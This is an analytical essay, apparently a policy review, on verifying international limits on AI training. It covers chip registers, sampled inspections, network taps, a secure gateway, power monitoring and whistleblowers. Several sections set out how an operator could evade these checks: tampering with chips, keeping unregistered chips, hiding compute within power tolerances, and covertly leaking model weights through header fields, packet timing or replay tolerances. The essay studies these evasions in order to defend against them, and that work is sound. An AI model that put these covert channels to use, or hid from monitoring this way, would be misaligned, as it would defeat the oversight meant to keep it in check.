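Tamper-evident hardware, which shows permanent marks if someone interferes with it, is most useful when the owner wants to keep tampering secret. It works only if an inspector later looks at the chip and the owner fears the result. CNAS thinks it could be secure enough wherever occasional inspections are possible, and calls it a relatively feasible next step. If the owner is willing to tamper openly, the chip needs active defenses. FlexHEG's designers want their secure processor to wipe its secrets when it detects an intrusion, but they concede that early versions may be less secure.

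Ansari sorts adversaries by their resources. A commercial company would mostly look for weaknesses in software, such as a badly enforced secure boot. A well-funded private group could carry out some physical attacks with equipment that anyone can buy. A state with a semiconductor laboratory could alter the circuits inside a chip, but it could not plausibly afford to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari concludes that protection is good enough if cheating costs private actors more than complying, and if a state that cheats leaves evidence.

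The argument from cost works well for attacks that take the same effort on every chip, but it is weaker if the attacker can reuse what it learns. A state might open one chip, find a flaw in the firmware and exploit it on thousands of others without opening them.

### Changes made at the factory

Ansari thinks states pose a more serious threat when they compromise the supply chain than when they attack individual chips. Someone who alters the design, or interferes with manufacturing or packaging, can put the same backdoor into a whole production run. An inspector looking for tampering would then find every seal intact and every chip identical to the others.

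Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed ways to check chips for hidden changes, from design through to manufacturing, and found that none is sufficient alone. Cankaya and colleagues list three of the attacks that the survey covers:

- A chip designer may buy a ready-made circuit from another company without knowing that it contains a malicious function.
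- A factory may change the impurities that give a transistor its electrical properties. The transistor then behaves differently, although the layout of the circuit stays the same.
- A packaging plant may replace the piece of silicon inside the package with another one.

Software updates can't repair any of these once the chip is in use. Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of check and focusing them on the chips where a successful attack would do the most harm. Manufacturers are secretive about their processes, so the researchers suggest having neutral third parties do the checking and having companies share data in ways that protect trade secrets.

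The Verifier may suspect a chipmaker in the Prover's country of hiding a way to turn off logging, and the Prover may suspect one in the Verifier's country of hiding a way to steal its weights. A neutral checking body would have to satisfy both sides, and it could not do so by inspecting only the finished chips.

### Seals, a register and random inspection

Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's secure boot and attestation, so he relies on detecting the tampering afterwards. He argues that most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide, especially if the chip also has tamper-evident packaging. Any altered chip in the data centre could therefore expose a Prover that wants to appear compliant.

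Inspectors need only one incriminating chip from each large run, so they can examine a sample of chips. They choose serial numbers at random from a register of who owns each chip. They can visit the data centre, or the Prover can remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site, which may suit a Prover that doesn't want foreign inspectors in its buildings. The inspectors confirm each chip's serial number, read the hashes of any weight snapshots and look for damage to the logging and security hardware.

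Building the register would require an international group of governments to track chips from the factory. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants in 2023 that could make chips at the 14-nanometre level or better, which efficient AI training needs. The silicon wafers then go to other companies for cutting and packaging, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for any that went missing. The register would link each finished chip's serial number to its buyer, who would have to report any later sale or loss. Shavit would exempt the few data-centre chips that individuals buy.

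An operator could try to avoid an inspection by claiming that the requested chips had just left for another site. To prevent this, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) suggests requiring facilities to keep each chip for a minimum time after it arrives.

### How many chips to inspect

Shavit calculates the number of inspections from seven quantities:

- H is the size of the run in FLOP
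- a is the number of FLOP that one chip can do in a day
- T is the length of the run in days
- C is the number of chips that the Prover owns
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day
- p is the chance of detection that the Verifier wants
- s is the number of chips to inspect

In T days, one chip can do aT FLOP, so the run needs at least H/(aT) chips. If the Verifier picks one of the Prover's chips at random, the chance that it took part is therefore

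H/(aTC)

The chip must also have recorded a snapshot during the run. Snapshots come at random times, with an average of fT per chip, so the chance of having at least one is 1 − e^(−fT). Multiplying the two chances gives the probability that a single inspection finds evidence:

q = (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−fT))

Each inspection misses with probability 1 − q, so all s of them miss with probability (1 − q)^s. The Verifier wants this to be no more than 1 − p:

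(1 − q)^s ≤ 1 − p

Taking logarithms gives s × log(1 − q) ≤ log(1 − p). Since log(1 − q) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−fT)))

This is the formula for a run that fits into one monitoring period, with the inspections at the end of the period.

Suppose a Prover owns 100,000 chips and uses some of them for a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days. Each chip does 10¹⁵ operations per second, the peak 16-bit rate of an H100, so a, the number of operations a chip does per day, is 8.64 × 10¹⁹. Each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, and the Verifier wants a 90% chance of detection.

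- The run uses 9.9 × 10²⁴ / (8.64 × 10¹⁹ × 30), or about 3,820 chips, which is 3.82% of the total.
- The chance that one of these chips has a snapshot is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%.
- The chance that one inspection finds evidence is 0.0382 × 0.95, or 3.63%.
- The Verifier needs log(0.1) / log(0.9637), or about 62 inspections.

Repeating this every month would take about 758 inspections a year. Shavit's table gives 771, which matches a run spread over a whole year on 314 chips.

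Several Provers could try to hide a joint training run by each lending it a few chips, because an audit of any one Prover would be unlikely to find those chips. Shavit proposes treating all owners as one large Prover that holds the world's entire stock of chips. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP hidden among 10 million chips, the formula gives about 630 inspections a month.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Total chips | Chips used for 30 days | Share of total | Inspections per month |
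|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 100,000 | 3,820 | 3.8% | 62 |
| 10²⁶ | 10 million | 38,600 | 0.39% | 630 |
| 10²⁵ | 10 million | 3,860 | 0.039% | 6,300 |

The number of inspections needed depends almost entirely on the run's share of the chips. In the earlier example of 10,000 chips all working on one run for 29 days, the first chip an inspector picked would have about a 94% chance of containing a snapshot. When the share is small, halving it doubles the number of inspections. Raising the chance of detection from 90% to 99% also doubles the number, from 62 to about 125.

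A Prover gains almost nothing by using fewer chips for longer, because the longer run goes through more rounds of inspection. If it used half as many chips for 60 days, two rounds of 62 inspections would still catch it 90% of the time. Shavit found that stretching a run up to a hundredfold lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Finishing faster on more chips is worse for the Prover. If it completed the run in 10 days on about 11,500 chips, fewer of them would contain a snapshot, but 62 inspections would have a 99% chance of finding one that did.

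If H is set to a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, a snapshot from early in a run doesn't show a violation, because the Prover could have stopped before reaching the limit. Only snapshots taken after the run passes the limit show one, and a run that barely exceeds it will produce hardly any. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H. A Verifier that wants to catch every run above the limit can set H to half of it, which raises the number of inspections from 62 to about 126.

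### Chips missing from the register

The formula covers only chips that the Verifier knows about. If the Prover in the first example ran half of its computation on unregistered chips, the 62 inspections would catch it only 68% of the time. If it used 3,820 unregistered chips, no number of inspections of the registered ones would catch it.

A register would miss smuggled chips and many older ones. CNAS reported in January 2024 that people were already smuggling AI chips and might soon smuggle far more.

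For new chips, Baker describes how a Prover might build up a secret stock and how inspectors could respond:

| Way to obtain unregistered chips | Possible checks |
|---|---|
| A known factory reports fewer chips than it makes | Counters on its machines, records of the materials it buys, and inspection of shipments as they leave |
| A known factory hides some of its machines | Inspections that compare the building with its declared layout |
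| Someone builds a secret factory | Satellite images, and monitoring of the companies that supply factories |
| Chips disappear from a data centre or in transit | Random checks of serial numbers, and video surveillance |
| An owner claims to have destroyed chips but keeps them | Inspectors who watch the destruction |

The last of these deserves attention because large clusters have many hardware faults. Cankaya and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, in which 16,384 H100s suffered 419 interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate, a Prover with 100,000 chips would have about 1,400 interruptions a month. Not every interruption means a chip is dead, but a Prover could gradually write off working chips without reporting an unusual number of faults. Shavit proposes that investigators look into any large loss, but a patient Prover might avoid one, so inspectors would also have to see the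 discarded chips.

A register is feasible because few companies can make the most advanced chips. Ansari names TSMC, Samsung and Intel as the only manufacturers at the leading edge in 2023, and warns that this may not last. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, partly to avoid depending on these companies. If China made its own AI chips, other countries would have no reliable count of them unless it let inspectors into its factories.

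### Chips that run below full speed

Shavit assumes that the Prover gets the full 16-bit speed out of every chip. Real training runs are less efficient, so they need more chips and are easier for the Verifier to detect. At 40% utilisation, the run in the first example would need about 9,550 chips instead of 3,820. The Verifier would then need only 24 inspections for a 90% chance of detection, and the planned 62 would give a chance of more than 99%.

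Eight-bit arithmetic has the opposite effect, because an H100 does it about twice as fast. A Prover that used it at 40% utilisation would need about 4,770 chips, which is still more than Shavit assumed, so his margin covers this case on an H100. It would not cover chips several times as fast, so the Verifier would have to recalculate for each new generation. With chips three times as fast, 62 inspections would become about 190. More efficient algorithms would increase the work in the same way.

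### Tampering that leaves no trace

The inspectors' ability to recognise an altered chip is much harder to estimate. Suppose the Prover alters all 3,820 chips so that they record no snapshots. The only remaining evidence is the physical damage, so detection depends on how often an inspector who examines an altered chip notices that damage.

| Chance of noticing an altered chip | Chance that 62 inspections catch the run | Inspections needed for a 90% chance |
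|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91% | 59 |
| 50% | 70% | 119 |
| 10% | 21% | 602 |
| 1% | 2% | 6,000 |

On these figures, even mediocre inspectors could catch most violations by examining more chips if, as the calculation assumes, each chip gives them a separate chance to notice tampering. In practice, the Prover would probably use the same method on all of them, so inspectors who can't see it on one chip may not see it on any. If there is a 50% chance that the Prover has found a method that leaves no trace, the Verifier can't have much more than a 50% chance of catching the tampering, however many chips it inspects.

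Shavit's claim that attacks leave damage covers most hardware attacks, but not all. Side-channel attacks on a chip's keys don't necessarily leave a mark. Ansari points out that good protection against them takes chip space, power and careful design, and thinks the small security blocks in one proposed off-switch may not have room for it.

The Verifier could look for such methods before the Prover finds them. CNAS recommends that the US government pay outsiders to report flaws in chips' security hardware, starting with a public prize for attacks on existing chips. Baker suggests video surveillance of storage sites and data centres, which could show someone removing a chip even if the chip looked untouched. Altering thousands of chips would also involve many people, and one of them might report it or reveal it to inspectors with the right to interview staff.

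An inspector who finds a damaged chip has to decide whether the owner tampered with it, since a technician may have broken the seal by accident. Baker describes how nuclear inspectors handle such cases. They first ask the state for an explanation, then may repeat their measurements or ask for access to more places. Something similar could work for chips if the Verifier can quickly inspect more chips from the same building. If the damage was accidental, the others should be intact.

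Inspecting chips may not settle every doubt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, requires the operator to switch chips off if the available methods cannot give enough assurance that they are not doing prohibited work. Inspectors, or another approved method, then continually confirm that the chips stay off. This is far easier than verifying what a running chip is doing, because a chip without power cannot train a model, whatever its owner has done to it. It is also extremely expensive for the owner, who loses the use of the machines.

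### Inspectors and their cost

Shavit estimates that a worldwide system would need about 232 inspectors if each can check 1,000 chips a year. He assumes 10 million chips, more than five times the global stock in 2022, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end, with 90% probability, would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

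A thousand chips a year is about four per working day. That seems reasonable for reading a serial number, downloading a log and checking a seal, especially if the chips come to a central site. A search for microscopic changes could take far longer. If each chip took a week, an inspector would check about 50 a year and the system would need more than 4,600 inspectors. It would make sense to do quick checks on most chips and examine a few in a laboratory.

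The total also grows with the number of chips in the world. For a run of fixed size, 100 million chips of the same speed would need about 2,320 inspectors. The Verifier could avoid this growth by raising the limit as the number of chips rises, but it would then miss runs it once considered large enough to worry about.

Baker reached a similarly hopeful conclusion by comparing AI chip inspections with the IAEA's existing work. The agency spent about $150 million on verification in 2022. In both 2019 and 2020, it carried out about 2,900 field inspections and checked 25,000 seals. Baker estimates that it also examines around 140,000 items a year during inventories. He cautiously assumes that there are 2.5 billion AI chips in the world and that a violation would use 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would then need to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance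 of catching it. Even the higher figure is only about four times the number of items he estimates the IAEA examines during inventories.

Baker concludes that the direct cost of inspections would be lower than what states already accept for nuclear material, or roughly similar, by which he means less than ten times as high. The estimate leaves out the cost of developing and building the security features, and any slowdown in training. It also depends on someone first inventing a secure way to inspect chips without exposing the owner's secrets.

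Nuclear treaties give some hope that inspections can protect secrets. When American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles, the hosts draped a soft cover over the warheads to hide their design. Removing the storage drives before a chip inspection has the same purpose. It is harder to hide secrets on chips, because the inspector has to read a log from the same device that held the secret weights.

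### What nuclear inspectors caught and missed

Baker found no case in about 50 years in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared facility under the IAEA's standard safeguards. Like the Verifier in Shavit's example, the agency aims for a detection probability of at least 90% for the most sensitive material, and it uses random samples to achieve this. The absence of attempts suggests that inspections deter states, but it also means that the inspections are untested against a determined effort.

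The same safeguards did badly against secret sites. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built hidden nuclear facilities while under them, and inspections alone did not reveal the facilities. Iraq came close to making a weapon, doing some of the work in buildings next to those inspectors visited. Other countries discovered how far it had got only after they defeated it in the 1991 Gulf War. The negotiators of the original system had left secret sites out, partly because they expected national intelligence agencies to find them.

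For AI chips, this history supports the sampling formula more than it supports the register. Random inspection works well when inspectors know what they are sampling from. A state that wanted to hide a training run would do better to acquire unregistered chips than to tamper with registered ones, just as Iraq avoided its declared facilities.

After Iraq, the IAEA negotiated an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any location at short notice. Baker knows of no major failure under these stronger rules, but Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons programme while subject to them. The agency still depends on tips from intelligence services to know where to look. In 2021, it had not finished checking for undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 states where the protocol was in force.

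Inspections cannot stop a country from leaving a treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty several years before it acquired nuclear weapons. A country that left an AI treaty would keep its chips and, as an open adversary, would have no reason to care about broken seals. Inspections could at best give other countries some warning.

The nuclear system was also slow to improve. Inspectors could adopt some new technologies after a majority vote, but each state had to ratify the Additional Protocol separately, and many have not. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI chips and giving its inspectors enough authority from the start to close gaps as they find them.

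## Can training be verified without trusting the AI chip?

Since an owner or a factory might compromise the AI chip, the Verifier could instead collect evidence from outside it. Large runs send data along cables between chips, and every operation uses electricity, whatever the chip's firmware reports. Baker and colleagues propose recording this traffic and the power use with separate devices. Engineers can design such a device for security alone, whereas an AI chip also has to be fast and reach the market quickly.

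The Prover will worry that these devices could spy on it or sabotage its machines. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple, published design. The Prover could scan the devices, take apart a random sample and limit how much data they send out. The Verifier could buy them from suppliers it trusts and regularly inspect the devices' seals.

### Taps between the chips

A network tap copies or hashes the data passing along a cable. Inside a cluster, this data includes gradients, intermediate results and, in some places, the kernels (programs) that chips run. A tap would reveal the most on the connections between a chip and its memory, and between neighbouring chips. But these connections carry terabytes per second through proprietary parts, so chipmakers would have to redesign the hardware to fit a tap.

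The links between servers are easier to tap, carrying roughly 100 gigabytes per second through more standard equipment. These taps miss whatever happens inside a server, but a large run needs more than one, since a server with eight H100s would take about 99 years to complete 10²⁵ FLOP. A tap would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to keep only a random sample.

The Verifier would re-run some of the recorded kernels on a trusted cluster to check that they do what they appear to do. It would then have to show that all the kernels together make up the declared program and nothing else. It could predict the traffic from the declared code, or reconstruct the code from the traffic, but Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. If it were solved, taps could support claims about which program ran on which data, and reveal large undeclared runs on the same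 cluster.

Encryption makes this harder because NVIDIA's newer systems encrypt the links between GPUs. This protects a run inside a TEE, but a tap would collect only unreadable data. The Prover could give the keys to analysis chips that it supervises, or turn encryption off during normal operation and lose some protection against thieves.

Scher and Thiergart describe a method that limits network speed and doesn't require reading the data. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. If each chip generates 2,000 tokens per second at four bytes per token, the group needs to send out only about a megabyte of text per second. Sending one full set of gradients for a trillion-parameter model at that speed would take 23 days, so the group could answer users but could not usefully join a large training run. Better methods of training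 over slow connections would weaken this limit.

### A gateway at the edge of the data centre

Cankaya and colleagues place their taps where data enters and leaves the building. Their Secure Gateway Device sits between the AI chips and the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. It handles outgoing data as follows:

1. The Prover and the Verifier each commit to a random number before seeing the other's. The gateway combines the numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. The result is random if either side chose at random.
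2. The gateway uses these results to overwrite parts of each packet's header that the sender can choose freely, such as port numbers. A Prover could otherwise hide messages there.
3. It releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could also carry a message.
4. It hashes the contents of a group of packets and sends the Verifier only the hash. The Prover keeps the original data.

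The gateway also hashes incoming data. The Verifier later chooses some of the hashes at random. For each one, the Prover must send the original inputs and outputs to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that the result has the same hash. If enough of these challenges succeed, the Verifier can conclude that the declared work left the cluster little time for anything else.

Both sides would normally have to trust the processor that computes the hashes. Cankaya and colleagues avoid this with passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre between two cables and contain no processor or software. One splitter gives the Prover a copy of everything that goes to the Verifier, so the Prover can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else leaves. The Prover also controls the timing of the hashes, to prevent the Verifier's processor from using that timing to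 send signals. Another splitter lets the Verifier check that the Prover has not changed the hashes in transit.

Hashes of very short messages could still reveal their contents. If each message contained a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the Verifier could hash all 200,000 possible messages and find the match. Putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing 100 packets together, makes this guessing impractical.

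Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of records are misreported, 3,200 random challenges would detect the misreporting with 96% confidence, since 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ is about 0.96. Random challenges would therefore work well against a Prover that invents many records to cover the time taken by a large hidden run.

It would work much less well against a Prover that smuggles out one finished model. In the paper's example, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs sends out up to 1,260 petabytes a year. A trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes, or about 0.00016% of that. If the Prover disguised the model as ordinary traffic, 3,200 challenges would have only about a 0.5% chance of hitting any of it. The Verifier would instead have to notice the missing computing time.

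A Prover could also hide a model in genuine answers. Repeated computations do not match exactly, so the replay facility has to tolerate small differences, which the Prover can use to encode about 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs at full capacity could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computations exactly repeatable would close this channel.

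Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts adding comparatively little. Storing a year of the 100,000-GPU cluster's traffic would cost the Prover about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. This is an upper estimate because it assumes every token travels in its own 200-byte message.

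The gateway makes it harder to get the results of secret training out of the building, but it does not prevent the training itself. It depends on physical monitoring to rule out other ways for data to leave, such as radio signals or power lines. Cankaya and colleagues leave that monitoring, and the replay, to other work. They designed the gateway mainly for models that answer users. At a training cluster, it could hash the data that enters and the weights that leave, but the Verifier would then need to replay training, which is harder to reproduce exactly than a model's answers.

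So far, the gateway exists as a design and a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at a data centre's edge carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,600 times as much. Faster versions of the individual components exist, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of similar taps to timestamp trades. But nobody seems to have published results from a complete working gateway.

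### Comparing power use with declared work

The Prover can't edit the readings of a power meter that belongs to the Verifier. If the Prover does extra work, the chips should use more energy than the declared work requires. But the Prover can change the energy per operation, for example by choosing another number format or voltage.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden work a perfect meter could miss:

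hidden operations ≤ ((r_high − r_low) × D + ΔE) ÷ r_hidden

D is the number of declared operations, and r_high and r_low are the most and least energy each could plausibly take. ΔE is the uncertainty about other uses of power, such as fans, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could take. Suppose the Prover declares 100 operations that take between 0.8 and 1.2 joules each, and ΔE is zero. The Verifier has to accept a reading of up to 120 joules. If the Prover uses only 80 joules on the declared work, it has 40 left, which is enough for 80 hidden operations at 0.5 joules each. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

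Measurements on NVIDIA's A100 showed that, in the worst case, hidden work could reach 1.16 times the machine's full capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format. This worst case combines extremes that a single program may not be able to reach together, but one specific schedule designed to match the expected energy use could still hide work equal to at least 0.41 of capacity.

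The limit becomes much tighter if the Verifier can re-run the declared work under the same operating conditions. With the strictest set of restrictions, the hidden share falls to 0.059. At their peak 16-bit rate, 10,000 H100s could do 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 290 days. If the A100 result applied to them, about 1.5 × 10²⁵ of those operations could still be hidden, which is above the EU threshold. The calculation also assumes that the declared work really ran, which can't be checked with a power meter.

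The pattern of power use over time is more informative than the total. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Gargiulo and Kulp later clamped a probe around one GPU's power cables and could tell the two apart in most cases. The most effective disguise mixed inference with LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights. A classifier that had not been trained on this disguise detected it 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a check for the brief dip in power at each weight update raised this to at least 98%. A single meter for a whole building would probably blur such details.

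Kimpson's monitor compares the electrical current with recordings of permitted work, so an alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI. It also flagged a program that performed the steps of training but discarded every update. Kimpson would treat such an alarm as a reason to investigate, like an anomaly under nuclear safeguards.

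Recordings that leave out some permitted work can also mislead inspectors. When Kimpson left idle periods out of all the recordings, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97% of idle time, which any inspector would notice. When Kimpson used idle periods to set the alarm threshold but left them out of the recordings that defined normal work, the monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no false alarms. Inspectors could discover this fault by running some training themselves, because the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of it, while the working monitor flagged all of it. This test might still miss a subtler fault, so inspectors should also try training that closely resembles the declared work.

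Current probes are easy to add to existing machines, but precise monitoring could require one for every chip, or millions in total. One sensor per rack would be cheaper and less precise. The tests above each used a single GPU, and nobody knows how well the methods would work on a large cluster. The Prover would want to restrict access to the recordings, because attackers have used similar signals to recover the structure and weights of models. The recordings can give the Verifier evidence that chips were idle or doing inference, but they do not identify the weights or data.

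### A secure processor beside the chip

The FlexHEG proposals would add a separate processor to each AI chip or small group of chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) divides the design into a Guarantee Processor, which checks the chip's work, and a Secure Enclosure, which protects the chip and the processor from tampering. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verification, but preventing future violations requires one that disables the chip when someone breaks in.

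In the strongest version, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the Guarantee Processor. The processor encrypts outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it, so it can identify which chips are working together. It could also save memory snapshots, or repeat a random portion of the chip's calculations and compare the results. At the end, it can sign a certificate that the run followed a rule, without revealing anything else about the model.

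Petrie and Aarne work out how these processors could count the operations behind a model. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. Each Guarantee Processor therefore keeps a separate entry for every chip and sends the whole list with the data. A's list then has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the list takes only about 30 megabytes.

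This method deals with a Prover that splits a run among many chips. To stop the Prover from splitting the run over time, the processors also record hashes of data from outside the cluster. An auditor would have to approve that data, or the Prover would have to wait, perhaps for months, before using it. Each chip's count still has to come from its performance counters, kernels or power use, and any error in that source carries into the total.

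The Verifier and the Prover must both trust the Guarantee Processor, but they can treat the AI chip largely as a black box. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen devices. Another option is to use three processors from different manufacturers and accept an answer when two agree.

Building the processor into new AI chips would give it the best access, but they estimate that such chips would take roughly four to eight years to displace older ones in frontier development. Engineers could instead add it to existing machines by replacing the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. The new card would not have access to NVLink traffic inside the server. It might be able to read the AI chip's memory directly, but in 2025 NVIDIA's confidential computing mode blocked other companies' devices from doing this.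 Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. That now looks very unlikely because none of the funded projects appears to be active.

### Choosing between the chip and its surroundings

| Method | Evidence | Training claims it could support | What has to be trusted | Fits existing chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features on the AI chip | Code, data and weights in memory | Weights, data, operations and other runs on the chip | The chip's maker, design and keys | Only if the chip is secure enough |
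| Taps between servers | A sample of the traffic | The declared program ran; no other large run did | The taps and the machines that analyse the samples | Yes |
| Gateway | Hashes of data entering and leaving | The data and weights that crossed the boundary | The building's physical security and the replay facility | Yes |
| Power sensors | Current or energy over time | Chips were idle or doing declared work | The sensors and the reference recordings | Yes |
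| FlexHEG | Traffic, and possibly memory and kernels | Operations, and which chips worked together | The secure processor and its enclosure | Partly, with a new network card |

Baker and colleagues say on-chip features offer the most transparency because they have direct access to code and data, while outside devices have to infer what happened. But chips already in use may have security flaws that no update can fix. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Outside devices are easier to add and to replace if someone finds a flaw.

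Their main weakness is imprecision. Baker and colleagues think they suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing, which is more likely to be acceptable early on, before better algorithms let a Prover do more with that share. A treaty could sensibly begin with gateways and power sensors, then add on-chip evidence as states replace their chips. Using both would also force the Prover to keep several independent records consistent.

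Outside devices reduce the need for attestation on the AI chip, but they need attestation of their own. With altered code, a tap could omit packets, a Guarantee Processor could sign a false certificate, and a replay cluster could approve a computation it never repeated. The Verifier needs to know which code each device has loaded, and the Prover needs to know that this code does not leak the Prover's secrets.

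Attestation is much better suited to these devices than to a training run. A tap runs one small program for its whole life, so anyone who knows the program knows much of what the tap did. If the source code is public, both sides can examine it and calculate the reference hash together. Updates could require signatures from several governments, as Petrie and Aarne propose for FlexHEG. The replay cluster is harder to attest because it has to run the Prover's own code on powerful chips. Within the gateway, the splitters partly replace attestation, since each side can check the output without knowing what code produced it.

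### Evidence from people

Whistleblowers and interviews need no new hardware. Scher and Thiergart expect both to be effective for a wide range of claims, while Baker and colleagues think their reliability is unclear. Large projects involve many potential witnesses. The papers describing GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors respectively, and the GPT-4 figure excludes Microsoft's staff.

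If 300 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 95%. For a group of 20, it would be only 18%. A state could also choose the most loyal people, watch them closely and tell each as little as possible.

Baker and colleagues suggest ways to make reporting safer. The Prover could send all relevant employees to regular private meetings in an office secured by the Verifier. Because they would all attend, attending would not mark anyone as a whistleblower. The Verifier could show them parts of the Prover's declaration and ask whether these match what they know. An engineer who has never heard of a secret run may still notice that the declaration gives the wrong number of chips. Both sides would agree on the questions beforehand to protect trade secrets.

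There may be fewer potential witnesses as AI takes over more of the engineering, because fewer people will need to know about a training run, or about a plan to alter chips or bypass a tap. Baker and colleagues expect some witnesses to remain, including the organisation's leaders and the staff who build and maintain its data centres.
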